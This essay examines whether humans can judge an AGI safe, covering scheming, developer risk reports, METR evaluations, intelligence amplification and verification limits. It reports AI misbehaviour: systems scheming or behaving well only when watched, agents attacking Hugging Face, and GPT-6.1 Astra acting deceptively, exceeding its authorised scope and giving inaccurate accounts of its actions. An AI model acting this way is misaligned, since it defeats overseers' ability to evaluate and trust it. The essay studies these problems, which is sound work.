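# Can humans reliably judge whether an AGI is safe, and would amplifying the judges' intelligence help?

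## What does it mean to judge an AGI safe, and who does it now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute where the boundary lies and whether any existing system has crossed it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards such systems, and at several points someone has to decide whether a system is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company, to release to the public or to trust with important work. The judge is the person, group or other AI model that makes that decision. In 2026 most judges are employees of the company that built the system.

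A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The form of misalignment that gives judges the most trouble is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim, because a schemer has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, while other authors reserve it for systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Even on the wider definition, a model that cheats on a coding test is not necessarily a schemer, since the cheating need not serve a hidden plan.

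The judge finishes by making an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, define it more narrowly, as the probability that the next system is not scheming. They ask that the assessment show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred systems rated at 1% risk is unsafe. The assessment can be a formal document of several hundred pages or one person's considered opinion.

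### Capability, disposition and safeguards

A safety test can examine a model's capabilities, its disposition or its safeguards, and people who say that a model "passed its safety tests" often don't specify which. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Disposition is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and isolated computing environments that people put around it. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, because it has no tendency to do harm, or because the safeguards would stop it.

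The argument that a system is safe because it is too weak to do much harm mostly doesn't apply to an AGI, which by definition matches people at most cognitive tasks and could do a good deal of harm if it tended to. The judge therefore has to rely on its disposition and safeguards, and disposition is the harder of the two to observe. Researchers can't responsibly put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see what it does, so they test stand-ins, such as its honesty in staged scenarios, and infer how it would behave when the stakes are real. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that every evaluation is a prediction. A university, for example, sets an entrance exam because it expects the scores to predict how students will do over the next three years, so the exam is only as useful as those predictions are accurate.

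Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the three judgements separately. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several milder kinds of misalignment. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Path to Astra*, its account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release. It treats the model's alignment as one layer of protection and the ability to detect and contain misaligned actions as a second.

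### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can mistake an unsafe system for a safe one (false acceptance) or a safe system for an unsafe one (false rejection). A false rejection costs the developer money, deprives the public of a useful product, and may hand the market to a less careful competitor. But the judge can test the rejected system again later.

If judges wrongly accept an AGI as safe, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment with physics, where nineteenth-century scientists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 ended this belief, which had harmed nobody in the meantime. A misaligned AI, however, may be deployed before anyone finds the error. A wrong acceptance can also undermine later judgements.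 In the development plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each accepted system helps with safety research on its successor, so an untrustworthy system would contribute to the research on the next one.

The errors of 2026 have been recoverable. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used the time to harden its training infrastructure. Anthropic raised a risk rating after incidents of its own. At both companies, people noticed the behaviour and had time to react. The fear of irreversible error is about systems that could act faster or hide better than these. It rests on argument, because nobody has observed such a case.

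Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an acceptance is worth. Suppose that a judge accepts 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and that 10% of the systems that reach the judge are unsafe. Then

P(unsafe | accepted) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

If half of the systems are unsafe, the same judge with the same skill does much worse. In counts, for 1,000 systems:

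| | 100 unsafe | 500 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems accepted | 855 | 475 |
| Unsafe systems accepted | 20 | 100 |
| Safe systems rejected | 45 | 25 |
| Unsafe systems rejected | 80 | 400 |
| Share of accepted systems that are unsafe | 2.3% | 17% |

When this judge accepts a system, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of 4.75 (95 divided by 20), whatever they were beforehand. To bring the chance that an accepted system is unsafe from 17% back down to 2.3%, the judge would have to accept only about 2.2% of unsafe systems instead of 20%. Even a 2.3% risk adds up over repeated judgements. If a developer releases twenty accepted systems, each with an independent 2.3% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 37%.

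These rates are invented. A doctor can learn how often a blood test misses a disease because the disease eventually shows itself, but nobody has a comparable record for judges of highly capable AI. Nobody knows what share of such systems is unsafe, either. An unsafe system that is good at hiding its aims would also change the judge's error rate. If unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, the ratio falls from 4.75 to 1, and the judge's acceptance is no evidence of safety.

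### Who judges in 2026, and on what evidence

Most of the public evidence comes from the developers. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests it ran before release. A risk report is a longer argument about how much danger one or more models pose and why.

In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described Anthropic's procedure for judging the model of that name: one team tests for dangerous capabilities, a second team criticises the findings, the result goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive decides. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

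Some of the evidence is staff opinion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for autonomous research work that would have called for stricter protections, and the company went ahead based on an employee survey. People who use a model all day know things about it that no benchmark records, but surveys of them are easy to get wrong. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model sped up their work by up to twelve times. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI models, estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because one person's faster work does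 not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

METR is also the outside evaluator that appears most often in these documents, and its terms of access have varied a great deal. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning text, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. These arrangements give outsiders real access to the system, but the developer decides how much access they get and sometimes what they may report.

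Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute examined GPT-6 Astra in an environment similar to those involved in the summer's security incidents, according to the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card that Astra is markedly aware of being evaluated, a problem Transformer also highlighted. This weakens any test of disposition, whoever runs it, because the model might be behaving well only because it is being tested.

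### Two decisions from September 2026

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and referred readers to its August risk report for the reasoning. It had raised the rating from "very low" three weeks earlier, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

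The rating of the new model rests largely on an argument that Anthropic published before the model's release. That argument depends mainly on the model's disposition. Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If the first claim is wrong, the second offers limited reassurance. Anthropic lists ways the first claim could be wrong: models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and they may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, although Claude is the family of models being assessed.

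In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. But the system card also reported that, when tested as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help with known biological or chemical weapons but not with novel ones, that it was still far from replacing the company's researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

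Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its finding on research ability, but that testing was modest. METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. It worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment and had not set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR therefore did not confirm the "low" rating for misalignment for Opus 5.5, though a reader who sees its name in the release announcement could easily assume it had.

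OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

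This was a judgement about disposition, and it shows that a developer's internal tests can stop a commercially important release. It may have been a false rejection. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI explained its decision in statements to the press, and describing a model as more deceptive than the last one does not tell them how often it deceived or in what circumstances. Withholding a model from the public also does not settle whether it is safe inside the company. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain acknowledged this, saying that development has to be safe whether the model stays in the company or goes to users.

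### What became of the promise of outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment and signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Its stated conditions for evaluators include expertise in how evaluations go wrong and independence, so they should hold no equity in Anthropic.

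METR had deep access to Anthropic in an earlier project. From 12 August to 29 October, it worked with the company's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the September commitment and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

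METR's results, published on 5 November, are less reassuring than those of the ten-day test. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. The September system card had reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. Both can be true, since METR looked at a later month, counted unreleased models and did not attribute the whole acceleration to AI. But they are close enough that the verdict depends on the method of measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

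Readers outside the company can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may well be right, but the public must now trust METR where it previously had to trust Anthropic. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

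### Intelligence amplification

More time and wider access would let judges see more, but they might still not understand what they saw. One family of proposals, usually called intelligence amplification, would make the judges themselves better at solving problems.

The idea of amplifying intelligence goes back to the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who discussed it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many possible ones. A person can build a device or set up a process that selects far more finely than they could alone, much as a crane driver can lift loads that no human arm could. If problem-solving is selection, then amplifying selection in this way also amplifies intellectual power. A judge who must separate safe systems from unsafe ones has this kind of selection problem.

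Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer later known for inventing the computer mouse, took up Ashby's phrase in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He was interested in people who face complex problems, and he treated a trained person and their language, tools and working methods as a single system. In his account, the system can become more intelligent even if the person in it is no cleverer than before.

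The term now covers anything that raises the problem-solving ability of human judges, which is broader than what Engelbart meant. Biological enhancement would raise people's cognitive ability through, for example, embryo selection, gene editing, drugs or brain implants. AI help gives judges AI systems that look for flaws, explain evidence or argue opposing sides of a question. Group organisation pools many people's estimates or divides the work among them, in the hope that the group will judge better than its members would alone.

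## Can people recognise a general intelligence and measure its abilities?

The case for amplifying human judges starts from several writers' claims that an unaided person could not survey what an AGI might do, rank its intelligence, predict its choices or follow its explanations, however much access the developer allowed. These four claims rest on different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

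### A space of concepts too large to survey

*AI Safety and General Collective Intelligence* (Williams, 2020) describes thought as movement through a space whose points are concepts. In this model, reasoning means following a path from one concept to another, and a mind is stuck on a problem when it lacks such a path. Williams defines intelligence as the volume of this space that a mind can cover per unit of time.

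In this picture, a specialised AI tool adds only a thin rod to the volume its user can reach. Someone with a chess program gets much further in one direction and no further in any other. Someone with a thousand such tools still has to find the right one and connect its output to everything else, so the human mind at the centre becomes the bottleneck. An AGI would join all the rods into one process of reasoning. It would also be an actor rather than a tool, making choices that nobody had fixed in advance. Williams then argues roughly as follows:

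1. To tell whether any behaviour of a system is safe, one must be able to model all of its behaviour, and how safe that behaviour is in every context.
2. An AGI could come up with new behaviour exponentially faster than any person or ordinary group could assess it.
3. People therefore cannot reliably assure its safety.

Williams concludes that people could recognise a general intelligence and measure its abilities only by using a platform that merges them into a far stronger collective problem-solver, and calls this finding "pending experimental confirmation". Nobody has built the platform, and researchers have demonstrated only some elements of the concept space, in simulation.

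Judges rarely need to model everything a system might do. An engineer can certify a bridge by working out the heaviest load it must carry and checking that it holds, without modelling every vehicle that will cross it. Judges of AI can look for similar limits. For example, they can show that a system has no route to the internet without listing what it would do there. If "reliably" means "with certainty", Williams is right that people can't reliably judge whether an AGI is safe, but an overall safety assessment can only be a probability.

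The definition of intelligence also combines two advantages. A mind can cover more volume per hour because it moves faster, or because it reaches concepts that other minds never reach. If the AGI is only faster, the judge can slow it down or take longer, much as an auditor can spend months on a transaction that took a second, but extra time won't help if the AGI relies on concepts that no human could acquire. The argument for a hard human limit holds only if the AGI has the second advantage, and we can't tell whether it does from the volume it covers per unit of time.

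### Ranking a mind unlike one's own

*The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024) gives a more precise version of the worry. It defines general intelligence relative to a "sensory scope", the range of inputs a system can receive. A system is generally intelligent within its scope if it can fit its responses to different inputs, build complex responses out of simple ones, and succeed about equally often across the whole range. Suppose two systems each succeed 80% of the time, but one succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of input, while the other always succeeds on four-fifths of them and always fails on the rest. By this measure, the first is more general. Systems with different scopes are harder to compare, because one may do very well in a simple environment and the other moderately well in a complex one.

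In an April 2025 preprint, *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents*, Dolgikh argues that an assessor can rank another learner both accurately and efficiently only if the two are cognitively close. "Efficiently" means without independently resampling the learner's whole environment and the distribution of its responses. The claim still allows a test of a dissimilar learner to be accurate but exhaustive, or efficient but unreliable. It rules out using a shortcut that people often use on each other, which is to infer one ability from another. An examiner who sees a student solve a hard integral assumes that the student can also add fractions, because people who can do the first can nearly always do the second. The examiner has no such basis for assuming this about a mind with a different history.

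Random sampling avoids part of the problem. If a tester draws 300 tasks at random from the system's whole scope and the system succeeds at all of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of that scope, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds however strange the system's internal workings are. But the tester must be able to draw tasks from the entire scope and recognise success at each one. If the system perceives or manipulates things no person does, the tester may be unable to do either, and Dolgikh's conclusion is most plausible for such systems.

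*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), another preprint, develops the same framework and describes how evaluation gradually becomes less accurate as the evaluator and the system diverge. It also orders minds only partially, so some pairs have no ranking. Neither preprint had been peer reviewed when it was posted, and neither shows that present systems are too different from humans to assess. Language models have a good deal in common with their human judges because developers train them largely on human writing. Dolgikh is mainly worried about later systems that learn by exploring on their own and become less like us.

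An evaluator who knows little about the subject being tested can underestimate or overestimate its intelligence. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) points out that people underestimated the intelligence of animals for many years, but also tend to overestimate machines that look human. For a safety judge, underestimating is usually worse, because it supports the argument that a system is too weak to do harm.

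Yet people have been measuring minds stronger than their own for decades. Chess federations rate players by results, and the official who computes the ratings needn't understand a single winning move. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. If the actual score differs, the ratings change. This works even for chess programs that no human can beat, regardless of how they choose their moves.

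Chess skill is unusually easy to measure because the rules define the tasks and determine who won. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sets stricter conditions for comparing intelligence rather than skill. Two systems' learning efficiency can be compared fairly only if they share a scope of tasks, start with comparable knowledge, and are assessed at a fixed level of skill. Even in chess, a rating can't measure how strong a player is unless opponents sometimes win or draw. A player who scores 99 out of 100 is about 800 points stronger than the opposition, but one who scores 100 out of 100 could be 1,000 or 5,000 points stronger.

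### Predicting a stronger player

When the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that writers who made predictions by extrapolating from technology came up against "an opaque wall across the future".

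*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, gives a tighter argument using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its exact moves unaided.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can predict precisely and consistently what a superintelligence will do, even knowing its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and his proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

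The proof rules out only predicting every decision. A weak chess player can still foresee many of a grandmaster's moves, such as an obvious recapture, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may make statistical predictions that are better than chance. The proof also concerns a system that is smarter than everyone, whereas an AGI might only be as smart as people. And a judge doesn't need to know each decision in advance to estimate whether the decisions will together lead to disaster.

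The outcome of a chess game can be easier to predict than its moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, yet he expects Kasparov to win. If a machine replaced Kasparov and picked moves at random, with the same probabilities that Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's moves, his forecast of the next move would not change, but he should now expect Mr G to win easily. The forecasts of the outcome differ because he believes that Kasparov chooses moves that lead to a win, and the machine does not.

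But Yudkowsky can make this prediction only because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win. An AGI's aim is in dispute. If a judge is wrong about it, the system's ability makes the judge's forecast worse, because a more capable system is more likely to achieve its real aim. The analogy with chess ratings also fails here, because results show only ability, and only as much of it as the player chooses to use. Nobody can learn from Kasparov's rating whether he would cheat if he could get away with it. Whether tests can reveal such dispositions is a separate and harder question.

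Chess is also predictable because play is confined to the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a top program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An agent with tools and a network connection has no such clear limit on what it can affect. OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of reaching outside the board when they attacked Hugging Face.

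Yampolskiy quotes two people who think much would remain predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that economic rationality would constrain competing superintelligences, and that people could forecast a system's values from those of whoever builds it. The physicist Michael Nielsen would use the laws of physics to exclude some outcomes. The limits set by physics are too wide to reassure a safety judge, because many catastrophes are physically possible. Forecasting a system's values this way would be more useful, but it assumes developers succeed in giving the system the values they intend, which is what the judge is trying to find out.

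### Explanations that no human can follow

A judge who can't predict a system might ask it to explain itself. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that this will fail for some decisions. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it.

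Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and the network's weights, which would tell the applicant nothing useful. A short explanation would mention one or two facts and leave out the rest, any of which might have changed the result. He supports this with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a shortened version of the model that keeps everything relevant, some decisions will have no explanation.

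The counting argument correctly shows that some strings can't be compressed, but not that a trained network or its safety-relevant features are among them. The conclusion also depends largely on the demand for 100% accuracy. A bank's customer mainly wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the bank's decision, and one sentence can answer that truthfully. Doctors, pilots and judges in court all act on explanations that leave things out. Such explanations are dangerous for a safety judge because the system chooses what to leave out, and Yampolskiy is right that a capable system could tailor a convincing lie to its listener.

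He also predicts a barrier at concepts that would take an IQ above 250 to grasp, because nobody has ever tested that high. This number means very little, because IQ tests rank people against other people. Scores usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a normal curve that far, about one person in 10²³ would reach 250, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. There may well be ideas that no human can grasp, but we can't use the IQ scale to find where they begin.

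### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, March 2026), a post on an MIT laboratory's blog, lists three questions without a good answer, including how we will know when we have achieved AGI and how to tell which of two models is more intelligent. By then, four researchers had already claimed in *Nature* that AGI had arrived.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They propose to assess machines as people assess each other, by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without examining their internal workings. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads,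 doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four researchers conclude that leading language models meet the first two tiers, and that the superhuman tier is more than we ask of any individual person.

Johnson also mentions a Turing test that other researchers at UC San Diego reported in March 2025. People judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. Conversation with a system is therefore a poor way to find out what kind of thing it is.

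Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He said we rightly infer intelligence from another person's behaviour because we already know that the person has a human brain and is not cheating with a phone. Similarly, once people start making convincing imitation fruit, you can no longer tell just by looking that an apple was grown. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals and pursue them adaptively. He found the *Nature* article's reply inadequate; it compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while answering only when asked. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by human tasks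 but dismisses the tasks that require a body as anthropocentric.

Maudlin's objection matters less for some safety questions than for others. A look-up table containing working instructions for a weapon would be dangerous whether or not it understood them. But the way a system produces its answers matters a great deal when a judge has tested it on a thousand cases and needs to predict how it will handle the next million. A system that has grasped a rule will tend to apply it to new cases, whereas a table may have a wrong entry anywhere.

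In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject an assumption behind much of this dispute, that minds fall on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that any way of weighting all those goals and environments into one score is arbitrary. In an invented example, system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning, and system B scores 60 and 65. A has the higher average if the two skills count equally (65 to 62.5), but B does if planning counts double (about 63 to 57).

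Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. So neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has broad, general intelligence. Dolgikh's test of a language model illustrates the risk of drawing conclusions from such mistakes. He gave it a slightly scrambled question about whether "bax" is less than "jax", and its confusion seemed to him to support the view that such models imitate reasoning. He acknowledged that this was a quick experiment without statistical weight. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, even a well-run version would have shown little more than a weakness with scrambled questions.

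Their view also weakens the sweeping claims about human limits. Yampolskiy's proof assumes a system that is smarter than any person in every area. A strange intelligence may be far better than its judge at writing software but worse at something else, so the judge's predictions could be wrong in one area and right in another. For safety work, a list of a system's dangerous capabilities is more useful than a verdict on whether it is an AGI.

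### Two yardsticks under strain

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve every puzzle. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes a model's actions to the task and manages what the model remembers. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison because it came from the standard harness that every model gets.

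The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while 99.9% is more informative about what Astra can do once its users have built good tools around it. A safety judge who saw only the lower score would have underestimated Astra. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably approve of the Foundation's caution, since excellent performance on one type of task doesn't establish broad ability.

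METR's time horizons are running into a different limit. METR records how long tasks take skilled people, runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". METR did not consider its June results robust either.

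This ceiling comes from the tasks, so it isn't evidence about whether Claude's mind is too alien for people to assess. METR could raise it with longer tasks, but people would first have to do those tasks to establish how long they take. If each takes a skilled person a month, about 160 working hours, then timing one person on each of fifty tasks takes 8,000 hours. This is an example of Dolgikh's trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, because measuring a more capable system accurately takes more human labour.

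*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a forum post, proposes measuring intelligence without human referees. In its "adversarial psychometrics", AI systems write questions for one another, and a system scores well if its questions separate the stronger systems from the weaker ones. People could then rank systems whose work they can't follow, but the ranking would not show what the top system can do in the world, and a system could hide its ability by writing bad questions.

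## Is a safety claim easier to check than to produce?

People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Most football fans can see when a striker is playing well, though few could take the striker's place. If safety arguments work the same way, an AI system or an unusually able researcher could write one, and a judge who couldn't have written it could still recognise whether it was sound.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hoped that AI systems would take over much of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, while people concentrated on checking the results. The plan relies on a principle he calls "evaluation is easier than generation". For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match, customers can compare smartphones they could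 never build, and a manager spends far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it.

Leike also estimates that a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. He notes that review committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). At that acceptance rate, disagreement on 23% of papers would mean that each committee rejected 46% of the papers the other accepted. Two committees can also agree because they make the same mistake.

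Leike himself cites nutritional supplements as a market where checking fails. Buyers can't tell whether a pill contains what its label lists without laboratory equipment, so shops sell many poor products. A safety claim about an AGI is more like the supplement than the smartphone, because using the system for a week won't reveal whether it is hiding something.

### A weak claim and a strong one

In a forum discussion of his essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike distinguished two versions of the principle. The strong version is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Wrongly rejecting a good proposal would matter much less, because an AI system can use more computing power to write others. Leike thought the strong version was probably false, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first systems capable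 of useful alignment research. He was fairly optimistic about the weak version, which is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

The weak version could be true and a judge could still fail to check a safety argument reliably. Suppose a team needs ten years to produce a sound safety argument and one year to check it properly. Checking is ten times easier, but a judge with two weeks may well get it wrong. The weak version sets no limit on the rate of false acceptance, which is what matters for a release decision.

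Leike gives another argument for the weak version. If proposals were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, so human research would face the same problem. A commenter in the same discussion replied that we check human work partly by trusting the human. A colleague may make honest mistakes but probably didn't design the proposal to look secure while being insecure. A judge who can't trust an AI system in the same way has to rely more on checking the proposal itself.

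### Problems with quick checks

The mathematical model for Leike's principle is a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose someone has 100 switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 3 is on or switch 17 is off", and wants a setting that satisfies them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, but checking any one of them takes a single pass down the list. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

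The analogy supports less than it seems to, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this point with a problem outside NP. It is trivial to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no computer can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "halts", the program loops forever, and if it answers "loops forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

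Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is "never prints the launch code". Given any program P, one can build a second program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the launch code. The second program prints the code if and only if P halts. A perfect checker for this property could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

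These theorems rule out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but a judge can still verify particular programs. For example, a loop that counts to ten plainly halts. A judge can also answer "can't tell" and reject the program. This judge never has to accept a bad program, though they will reject some good ones, and they can ask the programmer for a clearer version. Programmers can make their code easier to check by putting a fixed limit on every loop or by including a proof that a computer can verify line by line.

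Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model that runs for a limited number of steps on inputs of limited length, because a tester could in principle try every input. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 fragments long, far too many to test. Developers also train such models rather than write them to be verifiable, which produces billions of numbers whose joint effect nobody has specified. And a formal proof needs a formal statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "this system is not scheming".

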